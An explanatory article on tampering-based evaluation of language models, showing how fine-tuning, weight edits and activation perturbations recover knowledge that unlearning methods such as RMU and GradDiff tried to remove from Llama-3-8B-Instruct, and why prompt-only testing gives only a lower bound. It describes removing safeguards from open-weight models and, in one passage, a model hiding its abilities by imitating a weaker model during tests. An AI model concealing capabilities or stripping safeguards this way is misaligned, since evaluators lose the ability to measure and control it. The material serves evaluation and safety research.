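# Model tampering as a test of language model risks, and how fine-tuning reverses unlearning

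## Why testing with prompts cannot bound what a model can do

Model tampering means deliberately changing the inner workings of a trained AI model. Evaluators test language models this way by changing numbers inside them and measuring how much of the knowledge or behaviour that the developer tried to suppress comes back.

Developers train a language model, a program that continues text, on a large share of the public internet, so it learns information they would rather not hand out, such as how to hack or work with dangerous pathogens. They can train the model further to refuse requests for this information. They can also try unlearning, which is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model and keep the rest. To check whether either method has worked, most evaluators run an input-output evaluation, in which they give the model inputs and judge only its outputs. They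 often search for prompts that still draw out the suppressed information, which is called an input-space attack.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argued that this is not enough. They turned five kinds of input-space attack and six kinds of tampering attack on 65 models that had gone through unlearning. With at most 16 small updates to the weights, they recovered much of the removed biology knowledge from every unlearning method that had left its model otherwise usable. (In a 2024 workshop version, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, the group's term was "model manipulation".)

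### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply and add them, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how this arithmetic turns an input into an output. Che and colleagues made their models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights.

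Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input. Each prompt produces its own activations, so a change to them lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. The weights stay the same between prompts, so changing them affects every later answer.

Training sets the weights by many repetitions of one operation, the gradient step. The developer takes a batch of example texts and computes a loss $L$, a number that is high when the model predicts those texts badly. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The step then moves all the weights at once a short way in the opposite direction:

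$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Fine-tuning applies the same operation to a model that has already finished its main training, usually with far fewer examples, and a fine-tuning step is one such update from one batch. The formula is the same whoever runs it and whatever the texts contain, so anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that a developer used it to install.

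Updating eight billion numbers takes a lot of computer memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less, because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ in the model with $W + BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$, which are long and thin. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

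Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send prompts through an app or a programming interface. There are other levels of access between these two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists fine-tuning through an interface as one of them, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example. The customer supplies training examples, and the company updates the model without handing over the weights.

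### An attacker with the weights is not limited to prompts

Someone who has downloaded a model can not only prompt it but also fine-tune it, delete some of its weights, merge it with another model or steer its activations. Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, but such filters are trivial to switch off on a downloaded copy, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them, or force anyone to switch to a repaired version.

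Open models are close enough to the frontier for this to matter. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Z.ai can put protections around the version it hosts, but they don't apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware.

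A prompt-only evaluation of an open-weight model therefore tests it under a restriction that a determined misuser has no reason to follow. Che and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open-weight models but reported no tampering attacks in its red-teaming, which is testing in which the tester plays the attacker. Meta may have done work that it did not report. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports of most leading open-weight models still included no tampering evaluations.

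### The worst answer found and the worst answer there is

When the weights are secure on a company's servers and users can only send prompts, an input-output evaluation tests the right kind of attack, but it can still underestimate the risk. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary cooking assistant and a two-question safety test that asks how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and a cake out of an oven. Asked plainly, the assistant recommends a utensil and gloves, so its measured risk is 0 out of 2. When the tester adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the fries, and the measured risk rises to 1 out of 2. With neither utensils nor gloves, it is 2 out of 2. The assistant is the same in all three tests, and each score correctly reports the harm the tester managed to produce, but the first two underestimate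 the harm someone could produce. Gal concludes that red-teaming gives a lower bound on the true risk. More effort can raise that bound but cannot show that it equals the true risk.

The same thing happens with real systems, and by large margins. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. The model originally exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organises its attempts. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times, so the original 5% was not an upper limit on what the model could do.

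Could an evaluator simply try everything? Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the number of different strings of 20 tokens is

$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{102}.$$

Che and colleagues note that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe, commonly estimated at about $10^{80}$. A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. Twenty tokens make only a fairly short sentence, and current models accept prompts as long as whole books.

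The count shows that an evaluator cannot prove a model safe by testing every string. It does not show that harmful prompts are impossible to find, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish, similar prompts tend to get similar answers, and real attack methods do not search blindly. Some follow gradients towards promising tokens, and others use a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. If an evaluator tests a million of the strings at random and sees no harmful answer, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about three strings in a million are harmful. That bound is useful for judging the risk of accidents, but it still allows for some $4 \times 10^{96}$ harmful strings, of which an attacker needs only one.

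Testing with prompts reveals even less if a model can hide what it is able to do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and formalises the point for this case. It describes the evaluator and the model each by the pairs of inputs they can tell apart. If the model misses a distinction that the evaluator draws, it must give the same reply to two inputs that need different ones, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. If the model draws all of the evaluator's distinctions and some more, it can reply exactly as a weaker model would. Passing a test therefore establishes only a minimum level of ability. A safety argument that infers a missing ability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model was cooperating.

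This result shows only that such an imitation is possible. Mahran's theory does not address whether a given model could work out the imitation and keep it up. Similarly, the bounds in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concern models constructed as worst cases, whose behaviour depends on hidden features of the context, and do not imply that ordinary trained models work that way. The case against relying on prompts does not depend on either theorem, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% without hiding anything.

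Barnett and Thiergart themselves offer a serious reply to this argument: an evaluator worried about misuse only needs to search better than attackers will, not find the worst case over all inputs. They think this is possible in principle but that current evaluations fall well short of it. One of their suggestions is to give evaluators something attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task.

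### What follows from changing the weights, and what does not

The relation between the two kinds of attack can be put exactly. Let $h(w, x)$ be the harm of the output that a model with weights $w$ gives on input $x$. Let $w_0$ be the weights as the developer left them and $X$ the set of possible inputs. The worst that any prompt can do is

$$P = \max_{x \in X} h(w_0, x).$$

Now let $W$ be the set of all weights that a tamperer could reach within some budget. Leaving the weights as they are is always one of the options, so $w_0$ belongs to $W$, and therefore

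$$T = \max_{w \in W,\; x \in X} h(w, x) \;\geq\; P.$$

The proof is that the maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the maximum over any part of that set. The same argument applies to changes to the activations, since a change of zero is one of the possible changes.

A tampering test doesn't give an upper bound either, because no evaluator observes $T$ directly. An evaluator can try only finitely many prompts, so the result of a prompt search, $\hat{P}$, is at most $P$. Tampering searches are limited in the same way, since the evaluator can try only finitely many changes to the model, with finitely many inputs for each. The result, $\hat{T}$, is therefore at most $T$. Both results are lower bounds, and $\hat{T}$ need not exceed $P$.

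In an invented example, the worst possible prompt would score 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the evaluator's prompt search has reached only 0.35. If fine-tuning the model brings out 0.65, the tampering result exceeds the score of the worst prompt, even though nobody has found that prompt. If the evaluator picked a poor learning rate and fine-tuning brings out only 0.50, the result beats every prompt anyone tried but is still below the worst prompt's score. The evaluator cannot tell from the prompt-search and fine-tuning scores alone whether fine-tuning has exceeded the worst prompt.

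Tampering searches are also hard to make thorough. Casper and colleagues list what can vary in even a standard fine-tuning attack (the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm, the choice of texts) and judge that exhaustive testing would take too much compute. Safeguards that hold against some kinds of tampering have failed against others. Barnett and Thiergart add that, even with unlimited resources, fine-tuning needs examples of the ability it is meant to bring out, and none exist for abilities beyond what humans can do.

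The inequality holds for any $W$ that contains $w_0$, but the larger the budget that defines $W$, the less $T$ depends on the model under test. With unlimited steps and data, a tamperer could train nearly any model to do nearly anything, so $T$ would be high for nearly every model and would not measure how well a developer had suppressed a particular body of knowledge. A tampering result can therefore be interpreted only alongside the number of training steps, the number of examples and the kind of text used.

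There are two reasons to expect $\hat{T}$ to exceed the results of prompt attacks. The first is that weights are easier to search than prompts. Weights vary continuously, and a single gradient step improves billions of them together, whereas a prompt changes by whole tokens and the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to swap in. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks took less compute than the leading input-space attacks. The second reason is that tampering may expose a model that conceals what it can do. Mahran predicts that random noise added to the weights should push such a model back towards its unconcealed replies, which no prompt can be relied on to do. Neither reason guarantees that $\hat{T}$ will be higher, but in the experiments of Che and colleagues, fine-tuning usually exceeded the results of prompt attacks.

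### The comparison with structural engineering

Che and colleagues justify the approach with a principle from safety engineering, that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet in use, and preferably worse. Engineers design buildings to carry several times their intended load because they know neither the heaviest load the building will face nor every flaw in the concrete. For a language model, tampering serves as the extra load. If dangerous knowledge stays suppressed while someone alters the model's weights, then a prompt should not be able to bring it out.

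The nesting $T \geq P$ implies that a model that withstands tampering will also withstand prompting, but only if the searches for attacks are complete, and real searches never are. A model might withstand the particular fine-tuning runs that an evaluator tried and still give way to a prompt that works differently. Che and colleagues concede that the two kinds of attack may not share a mechanism.

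In comments on the online essay *we need a science of evals*, two readers questioned comparisons with aviation. One wrote that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions in which they must operate and can describe them with a few quantities, such as temperature and humidity, whereas a language model's inputs have no such short description. The other, commenting on a second copy of the essay, wrote that an aviation test guarantees that a plane can fly at least a certain distance. Nobody needs an upper limit on that distance, but a safety evaluation of an AI model must establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

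Attackers also look for weak points, unlike the wind and gravity that a building must withstand. An engineer can say that a beam carries three times its working load, but nobody knows what multiple of an ordinary jailbreak 16 steps of fine-tuning amounts to, or whether the two can be compared that way. The analogy is still a good reason to test with attacks stronger than the expected one, but it does not offer the guarantee that a safety margin gives in construction.

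### Two uses of a tampering test

Che and colleagues ask two separate questions, and the same experiment can serve for both.

One thing a tampering test measures is how vulnerable a model is to tampering itself. This matters wherever an attacker could change the weights: in open-weight models, in closed models that customers may fine-tune, and in closed models whose weights leak. Such a leak is plausible. RAND (2024), the American research institute, identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. One is to find and exploit an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software. RAND estimated an amateur's chance of doing so at below 20%, and that of the best-equipped states at above 80%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A year later, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic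 models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that both companies stood at or just below level 3 of RAND's five proposed security levels. RAND designed the higher levels for stronger attackers.

The other question is what tampering reveals about prompt attacks that have not been invented yet. It applies to every model, including those whose weights stay private. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the study, Casper (2025) called it the more interesting and more indirect of the two questions.

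The meaning of a fine-tuning result depends on whether users can fine-tune the model themselves. Suppose that 16 steps of fine-tuning restore most of a model's suppressed knowledge. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the training texts and a modest computer can do the same, and the remaining question is how many people have the skill and the motive. If the model is closed and offers no fine-tuning, no user can do what the evaluator did. The result is then only a proxy for what prompts could extract, and someone has to show that models that recover knowledge under fine-tuning also tend to reveal it when prompted. The test may still give a false alarm, because fine-tuning may restore knowledge that no prompt would extract.

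The choice of attack also depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to measure the real threat from tampering should use the data and computing power that a plausible attacker would have. If tampering is a proxy for prompt attacks, the best tampering attack is the one whose results track those of prompt attacks most closely, even if no real attacker would use it. Either way, the evaluator needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, which for a closed model requires the developer's agreement.

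## How unlearning methods suppress knowledge, and how their success is scored

To teach a model to refuse, a developer fine-tunes it on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The information stays in the weights, so a prompt that gets around the refusal can still bring it out. Unlearning aims to remove the information from the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this protects people even when an attacker jailbreaks the model (makes it comply with requests it should refuse), because the model no longer has the knowledge the attacker wanted.

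Refusal training also needs example conversations, whereas unlearning usually needs documents. The forget set contains texts with the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should stay unchanged. When someone asks about the removed subject, a refusing model declines, while an unlearned one typically gives a wrong or garbled answer. Some unlearning methods produce something closer to a refusal. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions from the forget set with variants of "I do not know the answer". They point out that when a model always abstains, it is hard to tell whether the information has gone.

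Unlike refusal, removing knowledge makes a model less useful for legitimate work, because much dangerous biology also has beneficial uses. Research on viral vectors, for example, supports gene therapy. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists. This only works if the company keeps the weights, and they mainly had such closed models in mind. They acknowledged that their first method, CUT, did not stop people from restoring the knowledge to an open-weight model.

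### Why there is no ideal model to compare with

Unlearning for language models grew out of privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the company may also have to deal with models that it trained on the data. In this setting there is a clear definition of success, which Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, state formally. Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on data $D$, let $D_f$ be the part to forget, and let $R$ be the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

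$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f).$$

The right-hand side is a model trained from the start without the forgotten data. The $d$ over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices and rarely gives the same weights twice. Liu and colleagues meet this standard by training a separate copy of the network on each task that a user might later withdraw, and deleting the copy on request.

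A model that learned dangerous biology from countless texts across the internet would be far too expensive to retrain from scratch without them, so there is no ideal model to compare the unlearned one with. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model might rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts that it kept. A personal record, by contrast, is a specific item that a developer can identify, so the researchers consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning.

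Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, tried to remove the knowledge of some of them, and compared the results with models that had never seen those authors. Inventing the authors made this comparison possible. Even when only two authors had to be removed, a statistical test could easily tell the unlearned models from the comparison models for all four simple methods tested. Researchers lack such comparison models for real hazardous knowledge, so they have to rely on an exam instead.

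### WMDP-Bio and the 65 models

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The evaluator gives the model the question and options, then takes as its answer whichever of A, B, C or D the model scores highest as the next token.

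Publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues had academics and consultants write questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of the dangerous kind, and removed whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. The biology forget set contains the research papers behind the questions but not the questions themselves, so an unlearning method has to generalise from the papers to questions it wasn't trained on.

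In each unlearning run, Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,600 excerpts from the WMDP biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 excerpts from Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Each excerpt was at most 512 tokens long, so the forget set totaled at most about 820,000 tokens. They applied eight unlearning methods and, for each, saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model) at evenly spaced points in training. They also included a model released by the developers of the TAR method, for a total of 65 models.

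The collection therefore includes models at every stage, from barely changed to heavily unlearned. Eight checkpoints from one run have much in common, so the sample is effectively smaller than 65, and Che and colleagues say they do not treat the models as independent data points. They also ran a parallel experiment on nine ready-made Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, eight with refusal training and one that a developer had fine-tuned to comply with any request. Refusal training does not try to lower an exam score, so they instead measured how fully each model complied with harmful requests.

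### GradDiff turns training around

The simplest of the eight methods, gradient difference or GradDiff, changes only the loss. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it, as ordinary training does, on the retain set. Maini and colleagues write the combined loss for a language model as

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w), \qquad L(S, w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \ell(x, w).$$

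Here $w$ stands for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set. For each text $x$, $\ell(x, w)$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training still takes steps that reduce $L_{\text{diff}}$, but because of the minus sign, these steps make the model predict the forget set worse.

The first term has no lower bound. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to $\ell$, one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, and one with probability one in a million contributes 13.8. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. GradDiff keeps rewarding increases in loss past that point, where the model does worse than uniform guessing. The retain term counteracts this, but it can't fall below zero. Che and colleagues also gave the forget term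 a coefficient of 14.

Che and colleagues' GradDiff model scored 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from guessing, but it could barely write. Maini and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when a model they had trained with a closely related method began an answer about a novelist's career and then repeated the word "running". Che and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as the inspiration for GradDiff, but Liu and colleagues warn against pushing performance as low as possible, because a model that does conspicuously badly on one subject reveals that someone removed knowledge of it.

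### Methods that redirect activations

Four of the eight methods act on the activations partway through the model. If a text on pathogens no longer produces activations with usable information, the later layers lack what they need to produce an answer.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues developed after CUT, does this by sending the activations for every forget-set token to the same meaningless place. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write out its loss, which in the notation used here is

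$$L_{\text{RMU}}(w) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_F}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_w(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{forget}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_R}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_w(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{retain}}.$$

$M_w(t)$ is the list of activations that the model under training produces for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ is what the original model produces for the same token. The vector $u$ has length one and points in a random direction. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), its entries come from uniform random draws between 0 and 1. The number $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars denote distance, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts from the set. The forget term is the average squared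 distance between the activations and the meaningless target. The retain term is $\alpha$ times the average squared distance between the activations and their original values.

Che and colleagues trained three early layers (5, 6 and 7) with $c = 20$ and $\alpha = 90$. Because the distances are squared, shifting the activations for Wikipedia text by one unit adds as much to the loss as leaving the forget-set activations about 9.5 units ($\sqrt{90}$) short of the target. Unlike GradDiff's loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Once the activations reach the target, damaging the model further does not reduce the loss, which is probably one reason the RMU model could still hold a conversation.

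Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations for all later tokens.

RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU. During training on the forget set, it searches for small changes to the activations that would undo the suppression, then updates the weights to suppress the knowledge even with those changes in place. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains the activations for harmful text to be as close as possible to Gaussian noise, rather than to a single target. It also uses a very small amount of GradDiff's reversed training.

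Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, trains the model to make its activations for the unwanted subject orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. If $h$ is the old list of activations and $h'$ the new one, the aim is $h \cdot h' = 0$, so that $h'$ has no component in the direction of $h$. Any direction at right angles to $h$ will do, and a space with thousands of dimensions has a vast number of them. Che and colleagues applied this condition at layers 10 and 20, and trained LoRA matrices throughout the model to meet it.

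### Imitated ignorance, rehearsed attacks and projections

Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to behave, on the forgotten subject, like a model that does not know it, which is a more natural goal than noise. CUT applied a similar idea to activations. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic, subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones, and pushed the activations for forget-set texts in that direction.

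Tamper attack resistance (TAR) is the only one of the eight methods that trains the model against fine-tuning, the attack that Che and colleagues found most effective in their tests. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for a few steps to recover the knowledge, and the training then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would recover less. Che and colleagues used 200 rounds of 16 attack steps, or 3,200 simulated steps in total. TAR withstood most fine-tuning attacks in this study, but it harmed the model so much that this resistance was of little practical interest.

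PullBack & proJect (PB&J) removes directions from the activations. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the projection

$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, for example, the result is $(3, 0)$. PB&J searches for directions whose removal does the most damage on the forget set while changing the model's outputs on the retain set as little as possible. Che and colleagues ran eight iterations on layers 3 to 6, with one projection in each.

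### The unlearning score

A low exam result alone cannot rank these methods, since wiping the model entirely would achieve one. Che and colleagues subtract the damage to general ability from the fall in the WMDP-Bio score. Let $B$ be accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $U$ general ability, $M$ the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. The unlearning score is

$$S(M') = \frac{[B(M) - B(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{B(M) - B(\text{guessing})}.$$

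The denominator is the largest drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy that unlearning could be expected to produce. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses at random on WMDP-Bio but keeps its other abilities scores 1.

General ability combines three tests. MMLU and AGIEval are broad multiple-choice exams and count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half because it rates written replies, and so measures fluency as well as knowledge. Its ratings go up to 10, and Che and colleagues divide them by 10. For RMU the calculation runs

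$$U(M) = \tfrac{0.64}{4} + \tfrac{0.41}{4} + \tfrac{0.78}{2} = 0.6525, \qquad U(M') = \tfrac{0.59}{4} + \tfrac{0.42}{4} + \tfrac{0.68}{2} = 0.5925,$$

$$S(M') = \frac{(0.70 - 0.26) - (0.6525 - 0.5925)}{0.70 - 0.25} = \frac{0.44 - 0.06}{0.45} = 0.84.$$

The table shows Che and colleagues' results before any attack, using the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. The last row shows the scores expected from guessing.

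| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench ÷ 10 | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
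| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

RR and TAR lowered WMDP-Bio scores by almost the same amount, 0.44 and 0.42. They ranked at opposite ends because RR left general ability nearly intact, at 0.6425, while TAR cut it to 0.2725. Most of TAR's loss came from MT-Bench, where it scored 0.12. Che and colleagues list 0.10 as the minimum score for that test on their page for the released models.

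The scores of TAR and GradDiff depend heavily on the weight given to MT-Bench. If general ability were the plain average of MMLU and AGIEval, TAR would score 0.71 and GradDiff 0.77, about level with RMU+LAT at 0.78. Both models could still answer a fair number of multiple-choice questions correctly after losing the ability to write a proper reply. Li and colleagues found that an older method, LLMU, ruined Zephyr-7B's ability to hold a conversation but left most of its biology knowledge intact. The model's MT-Bench rating dropped from 7.33 to 1.00, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%.

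Small differences in the ranking mean little. On 1,273 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so ELM's 24% and RR's 26% are both consistent with guessing. A change of one percentage point on WMDP-Bio shifts the unlearning score by about 0.02, which is more than the gap between RR and ELM. A gain on one benchmark can also hide a loss on another, as when RR's 0.03 gain on AGIEval exactly cancelled its 0.03 loss on MMLU. The results separate six usable models from two broken ones more reliably than they rank the six.

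### What a multiple-choice score can miss

A wrong multiple-choice answer does not show that the model has lost the knowledge, so Li and colleagues tested CUT in two other ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on half of the questions to read the right answer off the model's activations. On the other half, the probe did only slightly better than chance. Second, they ran GCG, an automated search for jailbreaking text, on Yi-34B before and after unlearning, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

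Both results gave some evidence of removal, but it was weak. A linear probe finds only knowledge that the activations encode in a simple form, and two questions are a small sample. Neither check involved fine-tuning, the attack that later succeeded against all six usable models in the table.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey that concentrates on gradient-based methods, distinguish three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model only stops expressing the knowledge. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the knowledge weaken. True forgetting requires a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. They conclude that WMDP and similar benchmarks detect suppression well but cannot certify removal, and that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. The second conclusion follows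 partly from the strict definition, since nobody has a model that never saw the WMDP material to compare against. Their criticism of the benchmarks does not depend on that definition, because a model that suppresses knowledge and one that lacks it can give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate an attack's success. With only four options, the text added by an attack might push the model towards the right letter on a particular question without recovering any knowledge of biology. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each attack to work across all the questions. A prompt that always favours the letter C, for example, does not help when the correct answers are spread over four letters.

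WMDP-Bio is a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge, and two groups have tested how good a proxy it is. Li and colleagues compared it with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models achieved similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. Che and colleagues made a tougher comparison, using a different test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Across their models, scores on the two tests correlated at $r = 0.64$ ($r^2 = 0.41$), so differences in WMDP-Bio scores account for about two-fifths of the variation in the institute's results. WMDP-Bio is therefore a useful indicator, but a model could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

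General exams can miss damage to subjects close to the forbidden one. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%, yet it removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a large loss in one barely changes the average. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the retain set. They had collected harmless biology papers for it, but CUT worked better with Wikipedia text, because training on related material tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. Che and colleagues also used Wikipedia text, and their unlearning score has no term for harmless biology.

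Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this kind of damage directly, using hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same fields and general Wikipedia text. One of their measures is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the hazardous texts and by about 100 on the harmless texts from the same fields, but left it unchanged on Wikipedia text, so a retain test made only of general text would have shown no damage.

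Ataee and Triantafillou also computed how sensitive the loss is to each weight for each kind of text, and how much unlearning changed that pattern. RMU changed it by 7.05% for the hazardous texts, 6.04% for neighbouring texts on harmless biology and computer security, and 0.24% for Wikipedia. Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the target to the size of the original activations, changed it by 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%. Ataee and Triantafillou class RMU's changes as partially localised and adaptive RMU's as mostly collateral damage. But the margins of error on the neighbouring texts are more than a percentage point either way, so the data barely distinguish the two methods. Both methods altered how the models handled the neighbouring texts about as much as how they handled the hazardous ones.

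## Changing a model's activations to reach suppressed knowledge

An evaluator can change the activations partway through the model, where RMU and similar unlearning methods intervene, and then run the later layers on the result. The weights stay the same, so any knowledge that reappears was either already in them or introduced by the change, and a good test has to rule out the second explanation.

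Evaluators have two main ways of choosing the change. They can search for a vector that raises the model's test score when added to the activations, or work out how unlearning shifted the activations and remove that shift.

### Searching for a perturbation

Che and colleagues ran such a search at the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, and at layer 5 of 32. In their tests, every WMDP-Bio question follows the same opening sentence, which introduces multiple-choice questions about biology. They added a vector to the activations of each token in that sentence and let the model compute the rest. The model processes each token using the activations of the tokens before it, so changing the opening sentence's activations can affect how the model processes the whole question.

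They took the layer-5 version from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which treats the model as two functions. Here $f$ stands for the layers up to the chosen point, and $g$ for the remaining layers, which turn activations into a probability for each possible next token. Let $x_i$ be a question with its opening sentence, $a_i$ the letter of the correct answer, and $\delta$ the added vectors, which are zero everywhere after the opening sentence. With 64 sample questions, the search can be written as

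$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} -\ln\, g\big(f(x_i)+\delta\big)_{a_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The quantity after the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the correct letter. The search uses this loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

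In each round, the evaluator runs sample questions through the model, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ instead of the weights, and moves $\delta$ a short way in the opposite direction. If $\delta$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the evaluator shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 5$ and a step moves $\delta$ to $(6, 8)$, which has length $\sqrt{36 + 64} = 10$, the evaluator shrinks it to $(3, 4)$. Che and colleagues used 600 forward passes (runs of the model) and 600 backward passes (gradient computations) for each attack.

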